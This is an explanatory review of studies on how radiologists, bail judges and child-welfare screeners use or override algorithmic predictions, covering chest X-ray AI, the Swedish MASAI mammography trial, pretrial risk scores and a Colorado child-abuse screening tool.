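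Radiologists can make two kinds of error. The first is to give the algorithm too little weight relative to their own opinion (b smaller than d), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. (The opposite, giving it too much weight, is automation bias.) The second is signal dependence neglect, in which radiologists judge the strength of the algorithm's evidence as though they had not already seen the X-ray themselves, and so treat two readings of one image as independent.

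Suppose the odds of disease are even before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist notices a shadow and puts the odds at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The algorithm also gives 80 per cent because of the same shadow, so its prediction adds no information and the estimate should stay at 80 per cent. A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent multiplies 4 by 4, gets odds of 16 to 1, and reports 94 per cent.

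Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, using a version of the formula that includes signal dependence neglect. This version fitted the data far better than those in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would report about 83 per cent, since 4 raised to the power 1.14 is about 4.9. Automation neglect offsets most of the double counting. But if the algorithm's prediction had been based on entirely new information, the correct answer would have been 94 per cent, and the radiologist would still have reported 83.

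Automation neglect cannot explain why the algorithm sometimes made decisions worse, because someone who merely underweights good evidence moves in the right direction but not far enough. Whenever they change their decision, a correct reasoner would have changed it too. Signal dependence neglect can move people in the wrong direction. The specialists found the two main conditions in about 15 per cent of readings, so an algorithm's prediction of 30 per cent, taken alone, suggests disease. But if a radiologist has already seen a suspicious area in the same image and put the probability at 40 per cent, that prediction may be a reason to lower it. The fitted formula raises it to about 47 per cent. In the experiment, radiologists who saw predictions between 20 and 60 per cent gave higher probabilities on average than they did without them, while the researchers estimated that correct reasoning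 would have led to lower ones.

The researchers divided the readings according to what signal dependence neglect would do to them:

| Effect of treating the readings as independent | Share of readings | Actual change in average error | Change for a correct reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points |
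| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

Weighted by their shares, the actual changes in error add up to roughly zero, which is the puzzling average result. If the radiologists had reasoned correctly, their error would have fallen by almost 8 points, or about a third. Training would probably achieve less, because the researchers estimated correct reasoning with a machine-learning model that took each radiologist's identity as an input, so it could also correct their individual habits.

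### Which patients need a radiologist

An employer could respond to these errors by training radiologists or by changing which cases they read and when they see the algorithm's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues analyzed the second option. For each level of the algorithm's prediction, they chose whether the algorithm alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the algorithm should decide the case. They assumed that a radiologist cost $10 per patient and the algorithm cost nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' treatment decisions that a false alarm was typically half as bad as a missed case.

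Radiologists using the algorithm rarely did best. When the prediction was close to zero, the algorithm helped the radiologist, but the algorithm alone did even better and saved the $10. When the prediction was uncertain, radiologists who didn't see it did better than both the algorithm alone and radiologists who saw it.

For airspace opacity, the algorithm should decide almost every case if missing one costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should read more cases, up to about 51 per cent, most of them without the algorithm. When set to minimize the loss from wrong decisions, this selective automation would also save $4.90 per patient compared with sending everyone to a radiologist. If radiologists correctly combined the algorithm's prediction with their own reading, many more patients should go to a radiologist who sees the prediction. Even if a missed case cost $10,000, the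 algorithm would still decide 21 per cent of cases alone, because in those cases the radiologist would only agree with it.

In practice the saving would probably be smaller. The calculation covers one condition at a time, but an X-ray may show several. If a radiologist has to look for a fracture anyway, automating the check for an opacity saves little time. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew they were getting only the uncertain cases.

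One of the experimenters, the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar, has since written an editorial with the physician Eric Topol calling for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists. Rajpurkar expects the argument to change once AI can handle the same range of tasks as a senior trainee doctor, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release on the editorial, *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (RSNA, 2025).

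### How much the X-ray experiment can show

The specialists' verdicts are opinions, so the algorithm's ranking depends on whose opinions are used as the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues used the consensus of the other participants instead, the share of radiologists whom the algorithm outperformed fell from 78 per cent to between 43 and 48 per cent. This standard probably overstates the participants' accuracy, because they may share habits that the specialists lack. The finding about assistance depends less on how accuracy is measured. Under six alternative measures, the algorithm's average effect ranged from an improvement of 0.6 points to a deterioration of 1.9, so none showed a substantial benefit.

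The benefit of clinical history is less certain. The specialists had seen the history when they set the standard, so showing it to participants could make the two groups agree more without making either more accurate. The benefit disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. It was also too small to distinguish from zero when the researchers corrected for each radiologist's tendency to overstate or understate probabilities. Clinical history probably helps with some patients, but the experiment does not prove that it helps much overall.

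CheXpert is also old. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports that there were about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices in early 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology. A newer algorithm would change the allocation of patients. If it gave fewer uncertain predictions, it could decide more cases alone, and if it could also read the clinical history, radiologists would have less to add. It would not necessarily correct signal dependence neglect, because even a better reading of the X-ray would overlap with the radiologist's own.

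Radiologists may also read scans differently in experiments than in the clinic. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* (2024), radiologists reread 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists had caught 61 per cent of these cancers and cleared 98 per cent of the healthy women. In the experiment, they caught 81 per cent and cleared only 67 per cent without AI, and caught 75 per cent and cleared 86 per cent with it. The software made them less likely to flag cancer, but this would have been much less useful in the clinic, where radiologists already cleared nearly all the healthy women. The X-ray participants behaved more normally, disagreeing with the specialists in about 19 per cent of readings, the same share as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients.

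The study's most serious limitation is that participants had little practice with the tool. About 60 per cent had used some AI tool before, but this one was new to them, and they never learned which of its predictions were right. Radiologists who work with a tool for years might learn when to trust it.

### Pulmonary embolism software in daily use

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed radiologists who used one tool for up to five years. The tool checks a type of CT scan for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. An American academic health system introduced it at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. The data cover 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans,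 including some from before the software was introduced.

Radiologists agreed with the software on 97 per cent of the scans where it found no clot and 84 per cent of the scans where it found one. They rejected 30 per cent of its positive findings in the first year and about 12 per cent by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2 to 3 per cent of the scans where the software had found none.

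The early rejections look like the automation neglect in the X-ray experiment, and their later decline suggests that this neglect can fade with use. But it is unclear whether the radiologists got better at using the software, having learned from later cases that its alerts were usually right, or stopped checking the alerts carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also mention a worry about liability, since a doctor who wrongly rejects an alert would have to justify that decision. We can't tell from agreement with the software who was right, and the study has no independent panel to judge.

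Follow-up scans provide only weak evidence about whether the radiologists or the software were right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan the software had read, 1,375 had another within 30 days. Where the radiologist had first diagnosed a clot against the software's advice, both found no clot on 54 per cent of the later scans. Some of the first diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have cleared some of the clots. The few patients who had a second scan were also probably unusual.

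Even after years of use, radiologists still differed in how often they agreed with the software. Some rejected half of its positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Women rejected 12 per cent on average and men 18 per cent. Experience had no clear relationship with agreement. Holding the cursor over an alert displays the key image, and radiologists who did this for about a quarter of the alerts agreed with the software most often. Those who did it much less or much more agreed less. Those who did it less may have ignored the software, and those who did it more may have examined its findings critically.

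The study is weaker evidence about productivity than its headline figures suggest. Each radiologist read an average of 5.3 of these scans a month before the software and 10.4 afterwards, while the average time from order to diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours. That time includes waiting for the scan, so it is a poor measure of reading speed. The number of radiologists reading these scans also fell from 309 to 187, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues acknowledge that changes in staffing could explain the higher volume. Faster sorting probably doesn't explain it, because for the typical radiologist 99.7 per cent of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan.

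The share of scans with a diagnosed clot was 10.1 per cent before the software and 10.3 per cent afterwards, and death rates hardly changed. Radiologists and the software disagreed on only 3.3 per cent of scans, so the software could have changed these rates only slightly. The study is descriptive so far, but the researchers plan to use the software's staggered introduction to estimate its effects.

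### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial in Sweden gives much stronger evidence about the effects of software in ordinary practice. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial tested whether software could make most of the second readings unnecessary. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's results for cancers found at screening.

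Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7 per cent that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were instructed to turn on these marks only after reading the images. The software did not clear women or call them back by itself.

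| | With software | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Meetings to discuss difficult cases | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |

Screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, an increase of 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent). The share of women who got a false alarm was almost the same in both groups, at about 1.5 per cent. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. The 48,444 readings saved are about a year's screening work for ten radiologists who each read 5,000 examinations.

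The radiologists often overruled the software. It flagged about the riskiest 1 per cent of examinations, and the radiologists' instructions were to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 39 per cent. Many of these overrides must have been sensible, because cancer is rare even among high-risk examinations. The software flagged 655 women this way, and screening found only 338 cancers in the whole group, so at least 317 of the flagged women had no cancer detected at the time.

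An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women showed a smaller increase in detection. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the rates were 6.1 per thousand with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the software better as the trial went on. The interim and full results together imply an increase of nearly 60 per cent among the last 26,000 or so women, which would require rapid learning. But that estimate is based on only about 150 cancers, and chance could explain the difference between the earlier and later women.

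Finding more tumours is useful only if it prevents harm, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one or within two years. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with the software (82 cases) and 1.76 without it (93 cases) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The trial was designed to show that the software did not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent. The confidence interval ran from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase, so the trial met that standard but did not show that the software reduced interval cancers. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes the phrase "fewer missed cancer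 cases", but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 81 per cent with the software (338 of 420) and 74 per cent without it (262 of 355). The totals combine cancers found at screening with interval cancers. The difference should be interpreted with caution because doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the software group, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours to begin with. Chance may account for some of the additional cancers. Others were probably small tumours that double reading would have found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

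The types of cancer found are mostly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and most were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were still confined to where they began, and none of this increase was in the lowest-grade form, which is the most likely to be harmless. Among invasive cancers, however, the lowest-grade ones increased the most, from 67 to 100. The next round of screening should show whether finding tumours earlier leads to fewer advanced cancers.

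MASAI shows that a decision aid can substitute for expert labour without making screening worse. It does not show whether the aid substitutes for skill, because the published results do not compare weaker and stronger radiologists. It also does not show whether radiologists using the software do better than the software alone, because no group had the software alone. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test the software alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that one radiologist plus the software found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, and the software alone found 2 per cent fewer than two radiologists. Both figures are uncertain enough that the true difference between them could be small.

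The mammography and X-ray results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies made different comparisons and used the software differently. Agarwal and colleagues compared one radiologist with the algorithm to one radiologist without it. MASAI compared readings with software, mostly by one radiologist, to readings by two radiologists without it. The software in MASAI also determined how many radiologists should read each examination, which did not require a radiologist to weigh its evidence. This resembles the division of work that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, although a human still read every image. The radiologists in MASAI also saw the software's scores and marks, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the scores and marks from that of the sorting. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence readers, so that they would raise fewer false alarms in low-risk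 examinations and miss fewer cancers in high-risk ones.

The trial used one program and one type of mammography machine in one country, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* adds that the radiologists had moderate to high experience. Results from elsewhere are similar but less conclusive. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per thousand with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025), but it did not assign women at random. In Britain, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms. The system detected 54 per cent of cancers, including those that appeared up to 39 months later, compared with 44 per cent for the first radiologist.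 In a simulation, using it as the second reader cut reading time by 32 per cent. The researchers then ran it on new patients' mammograms at 12 sites, without affecting care, and had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram because the new images differed from the old ones.

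## Judges who overrule risk scores in bail decisions

Bail judges, like radiologists, must make a prediction about each case. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can await trial at home or must stay in jail. The judge may release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as drug treatment, or set money bail, which the defendant forfeits by breaking the terms of release. Defendants who cannot pay stay in jail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

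The main legal question in a bail decision is whether the defendant, if released, would miss court or commit another crime. The judge does not decide guilt or punishment at this stage. Bail is therefore close to a pure prediction problem, but someone still has to decide how much risk justifies jailing a person whom no court has convicted, which economists call judgement.

### What an algorithm might achieve alone

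Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model on past cases from New York City and estimated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. They could not observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. To address it, they used differences in leniency among judges who see similar defendants.

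Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 15 of them later miss court. A stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 12 miss court. The researchers can have the model pick the 10 riskiest people among the lenient judge's 90 and treat them as jailed. If 5 of those 10 missed court, then 10 of the remaining 80 did, so the model has done better than the strict judge. The researchers don't have to guess how anyone the lenient judge jailed would have behaved, because the model only removes people from a group whose outcomes are known.

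In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, releasing defendants according to a model's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. To simulate a policy for the whole city, the researchers had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. No judge had seen the model's predictions, so the study compares judges with an algorithm but does not show how judges would use one.

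### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw defendants' risk scores. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The decision aid added up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. It gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. About 16 per cent of defendants scored 6 for new arrest, which produced a recommendation to detain.

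Judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which took less than five minutes by video link. The report included information that the formula ignored, such as whether the defendant was homeless and whether a court officer thought they threatened a victim. Judges could override the aid for any reason. They overrode 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of those to release.

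A judge might override the aid because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers, or because they assess defendants' risk differently. Angelova and colleagues isolated the second reason by comparing each judge with the aid at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared the judge's choices with releasing the 80 per cent who had the lowest scores. They compared misconduct rates, meaning the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the aid did would have the same misconduct rate as the aid, however strict the judge was.

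The aid would have released some people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers again had to estimate outcomes that nobody observed. Judges worked shifts, and within each shift defendants were assigned to judges almost at random. For defendants with scores below a given cutoff, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They fitted a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. The line's value there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff were released, as the aid would recommend. Without the near-random assignment, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the aid.

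| Who decides | Share released | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with the aid | 83% | 15.9% |
| The aid alone, following its recommendations | about 84% | 13.8% |
| Nobody (everyone goes free) | 100% | 14.7% |

The misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the aid had chosen whom to release at the same rate. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the aid, and 69 per cent did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. For most judges, then, there was no team gain. Every judge had the aid, so the study cannot show whether it improved their decisions or helped weak judges more than strong ones. Angelova and colleagues repeat the main findings in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

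The claim about random choice rests on an estimate with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly all judges. It also depends on how the few defendants whom almost no judge released would have behaved if released. Suppose the most lenient judges release 95 per cent of defendants, with a misconduct rate of 14 per cent, and half of the remaining 5 per cent would misbehave if released. The rate for everyone would then be 15.8 per cent, almost the same as the judges'. The comparison with the aid is more certain because, at low scores, at least one judge usually released everyone. Even when Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the worst case beyond that, at least 87 per cent of judges did worse than the aid.

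The aid itself was not very accurate. By these estimates, jailing everyone it flagged would have lowered the misconduct rate by only 0.9 percentage points compared with jailing nobody. A machine-learning model like the one Kleinberg and colleagues built, using the same facts about each defendant, would have lowered the rate by another 0.4 points on average. This suggests that the facts on file limited accuracy more than the simplicity of the formula did.

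### What the better judges did differently

The estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the aid implies that the other 10 per cent, about six judges, did better. Its standard error is 6 percentage points, however, so the data barely rule out that none did. There is stronger evidence that some judges are consistently better than others. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that differences between judges persisted, which luck alone would not produce. A judge whose earlier cases suggested a misconduct rate 1 point above the aid's was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later cases.

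The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to pick out the six. The researchers instead classed judges as "low-skill" if they had at least a 90 per cent probability of doing worse than the aid and "high-skill" otherwise, so a judge could count as high-skill without beating the aid. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the aid's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. For the overall rate to be 2.4 points above the aid's, the high-skill group must have handled about a fifth of the cases. The gap between the groups is probably exaggerated, because the researchers seem to have used the same cases to sort the judges and to measure their results.

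High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the aid equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. To find out what else the judges relied on, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group using only the facts available to the aid. The two models performed almost identically, but the high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from contextual information the aid lacked, which helped the high-skill judges and misled the low-skill ones.

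Some of the misleading information was in the written reports. Low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. Low-skill judges were also more likely to release people whom court officers had flagged as dangerous, although those warnings did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

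Low-skill judges also became stricter after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants stayed about the same, so the extra caution did not improve the judges' choices.

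The release conditions that high-skill judges set may also have improved their results, independently of how well they predicted misconduct. These judges set money bail less often, and were 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, the judges got better results partly by changing how defendants behaved. The aid could not be expected to match that effect by ranking defendants more accurately.

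Years of experience did not distinguish the groups. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only statistically significant result among the eight characteristics tested. With eight tests, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck is about one in three.

### Scores in Virginia and Kentucky courts

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing across the state in 2002, aiming to reduce the prison population. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the score, but they detected no reduction in the prison population and no improvement in public safety. The 2019 version of the paper reports that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower ones. But judges overrode 57 per cent of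 recommendations to keep an offender out of prison and 27 per cent of recommendations against doing so, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, an article on immigration detention.

The overrides followed a pattern, which suggests that judges had aims the score left out, possibly including leniency towards the young. The Equal Justice Initiative, an American legal non-profit, reports that the formula added 13 points for being under 30 but only 9 for having been imprisoned five or more times as an adult. Youth predicts reoffending, but many people also think young offenders are less to blame. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, following the recommendations strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Stevenson and Doleac also report, in an earlier draft whose abstract appears in the AI Incident Database, that judges followed lenient recommendations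 more often for White defendants than for Black ones.

A risk score and a recommendation can have separate effects, but courts usually introduce them together. Kentucky introduced the score first, and Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this to isolate the effect of the recommendation. From March 2011, court officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk (scores up to 13) and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

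After this law took effect, decisions not to require money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 31 per cent, with no similar increase among high-risk defendants. Judges could already learn the risk level, so the law should not have changed their decisions if they cared about recommendations only for what they reveal about risk.

Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff. Before the law, those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because the officer described them as "moderate" rather than "high". After the law, the difference was 12.7 points. The increase of 6.2 points is about 40 per cent of the rate among defendants who scored 14, which was 16 per cent.

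The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of the increase could come from judges who had previously ignored it. This can be checked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The effect of the label there was 9.9 points after the law and about 2 points smaller before it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. If the label caused the whole 6.5-point difference at the higher cutoff, the difference would have been about 8 points had every judge considered the risk level. The law would then have added about 1.6 points through the label alone, leaving 4.6 points, or roughly 30 per cent, for the recommendation. Albright therefore estimates the effect of the recommendation at 30 to 40 per cent in these marginal cases, down from the earlier estimate of 50 per cent in Albright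 (2024).

### Blame as a reason to follow a recommendation

Albright argues that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Judges therefore have a reason to be harsh even if their predictions are accurate. After the law took effect, a judge who had released the wrong person could say that the legislature had recommended release.

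Suppose that a judge suffers, on average, 10 units of guilt or criticism for setting money bail and 100 for a release that goes wrong. The judge will set money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10 per cent. If the recommendation halves the blame for a bad release, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, so the judge becomes more lenient without changing any prediction.

The Kentucky results fit this account but do not prove it. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature or because they had to give a reason for overriding it. The experiment does rule out the possibility that the recommendation worked only by giving judges information about risk.

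Fear of blame can also make judges harsher, since releasing a defendant against a recommendation to detain is especially hard to defend. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) examined judges facing competitive partisan elections. These judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter after an unrelated violent arrest. Angelova and colleagues had treated this mainly as an overreaction to a vivid event, but Albright suggests that blame might also explain it.

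Misconduct changed little around the elections, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that such public scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively. But even a large change in how often judges followed the recommendations would have had a small effect on the overall misconduct rate. In the mid-Atlantic data, about 29 per cent of the high-risk defendants whom judges released went on to misbehave. If judges there had followed an extra fifth of the recommendations to detain, they would have jailed about 3 more defendants in every 100, and the misconduct rate among those released would have fallen by about half a percentage point.

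### Should the score decide?

These studies support an argument for taking release decisions away from judges. The law gives judges a single aim at bail, to limit misconduct while releasing most defendants. A score ranks defendants by risk more accurately than most judges do. When judges override it, misconduct usually rises, and nobody can reliably predict which overrides will help. A court that let the score decide would therefore have less misconduct, fewer people in jail, or some of each.

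One objection is that judges care about things the score omits. A judge who worries mainly about violence, for example, might accept more missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues tested this by counting only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and by weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. With the cost weights, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the aid. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps among equally risky defendants, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. At least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the aid in every group of defendants the researchers examined, whether grouped by race, age, education or type of charge.

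These tests would miss some other motives, such as sympathy for a defendant with small children. The law in that city forbids judges to act on such motives at bail, so a defender of automation can argue that a score is better for ignoring them. That argument does not extend to sentencing, where judges may lawfully consider how much an offender is to blame. Even at bail, a score cannot determine how many people to release, so automation would move that choice from judges to whoever sets the cutoff. About 90 per cent of Kentucky defendants fell below the legislature's cutoff of 14, but judges had been waiving money bail in only about a third of cases. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 would have matched their existing practice.

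The loss from replacing the best judges, another objection to automation, would probably be small. Based on the group averages from the mid-Atlantic city, automating every decision would lower the misconduct rate by 2.4 points, while automating only the low-skill judges' decisions would lower it by about 2.7. To get the extra 0.3 points, a court would have to know which judges to trust, and it could not tell from their experience. Past results would help, but the average judge released only about 500 defendants in three and a half years, so chance alone would typically move a judge's misconduct rate by about 1.6 points in either direction. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges what the best ones look for, or adding that information to the algorithm.

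The simulated gains also assume that judges always follow the score, which they do not do in real courts. The simulations therefore do not estimate the benefit of giving judges a score while leaving the decision to them, which is the option most courts are considering. Supporters of automation can reply that this is why they want to remove judges' discretion, but full compliance would also put every choice in the formula into effect. In Virginia, that would have included the 13 points for being under 30.

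## Social workers deciding which reports of child abuse to investigate

Most of the bail judges would have done better by following their risk score. Social workers who screen reports of child abuse also get a score they can override. In the best trial of such a tool, children fared better when workers had it, even though the workers did not follow it closely.

American child-protection agencies receive about four million calls a year and cannot visit every family. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied one of the largest counties in Colorado, where three or four teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. For each report, a team read the caller's account, searched the agency's records on the family and decided whether to send an investigator. About three-quarters of the discussions took less than 15 minutes, and teams sent an investigator in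 about 30 per cent of cases. An unnecessary visit can be traumatic for a family and takes an investigator's time, but a missed case can leave a child in danger.

The law settles some cases. Workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the agency has never heard of the family. They must not investigate a family with a long record if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect.

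### A score based on the family's past

The decision aid in the trial came from the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand. It is a regression formula fitted to about 500,000 Colorado records from 2010 to 2014. It uses several hundred facts, mostly about the household's past dealings with the agency, to predict whether the agency will remove a child from home within two years. Workers see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The chance of removal is below 0.5 per cent for a score of 1, 14 per cent for a score of 15 and 48 per cent for a score of 20.

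The formula predicted removal with an AUC of 0.76. The agency decides which children to remove, so the formula could simply be predicting how the agency behaves. But children with higher scores also had more of the hospital visits that often accompany maltreatment, and the developers had no hospital records.

The formula uses neither race nor the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly everything that went into the score, so it gave them a summary rather than new facts. The allegation was context that only the workers had. The agency deliberately divided the information this way, and it trained workers with examples in which following the score would be a mistake.

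Only a handful of state and local child welfare agencies had adopted predictive risk models by about the end of 2025, according to StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* The federal government has since promoted them in a 2026 issue brief, according to the think tank FREOPP.

### Fewer injuries with the same number of investigations

Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial randomly assigned families to have their scores available or hidden. The analysis covers 4,681 children. Teams did not have to consult the tool, but they wrote down a score in 73 per cent of the cases where they could see one.

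Grimon and Mills measured the children's later health with statewide hospital records. These records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families, which avoids the worst of the selective labels problem that affected the bail studies. The main outcome was a harm index that combines six counts, including emergency admissions, injuries and exposure to drugs or alcohol.

| | Score hidden | Score available |
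|---|---|---|
| Children investigated | about 30% | about 30% |
| Hospital visits for injuries, per 100 children | 16.6 | 13.2 |
| Children with any later hospital visit | 41% | 41% |
| Children in the worst 1 per cent of the harm index | 1.5% | 0.6% |

Visits for injuries fell by 21 per cent. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.068). The harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). In an earlier version of the paper, Grimon and Mills (2025) reported a 29 per cent fall in injuries, but that figure seems to have covered only children reported in the trial's first year, whereas the newer one covers all the children.

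The evidence for a benefit is good but not overwhelming. Grimon and Mills specified the hospital outcomes in advance, but not how they would combine them into an index. Other ways of combining them gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.10. The result may also depend on very few children. Judging from the table, about 31 children in the control group and 16 in the slightly larger tool group were in the worst 1 per cent. If such children were typically 5 standard deviations above the average, the difference in their numbers would account for nearly all of the fall in the index.

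The share of children with any hospital visit hardly changed, so families had not simply stopped going. New reports to the agency fell by only 5 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Grimon and Mills consider new reports a poor measure of safety because they depend on who is watching the family.

The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. Grimon and Mills compare this with $1.25 million in public savings, assuming that the tool spared about 20 children from maltreatment and that this saved $62,500 per child. Many of these children had probably suffered maltreatment already, so the true saving may be smaller, but a quarter of the $1.25 million would still cover the cost.

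### Differences between groups of children

Critics of these tools worry that relying on past records will lead agencies to watch poor and minority families even more closely. In the control group, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm on average than other children. With the tool, the estimated gaps shrank by 55 to 82 per cent, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. The estimate for Black children is especially uncertain because the study included only 170 of them.

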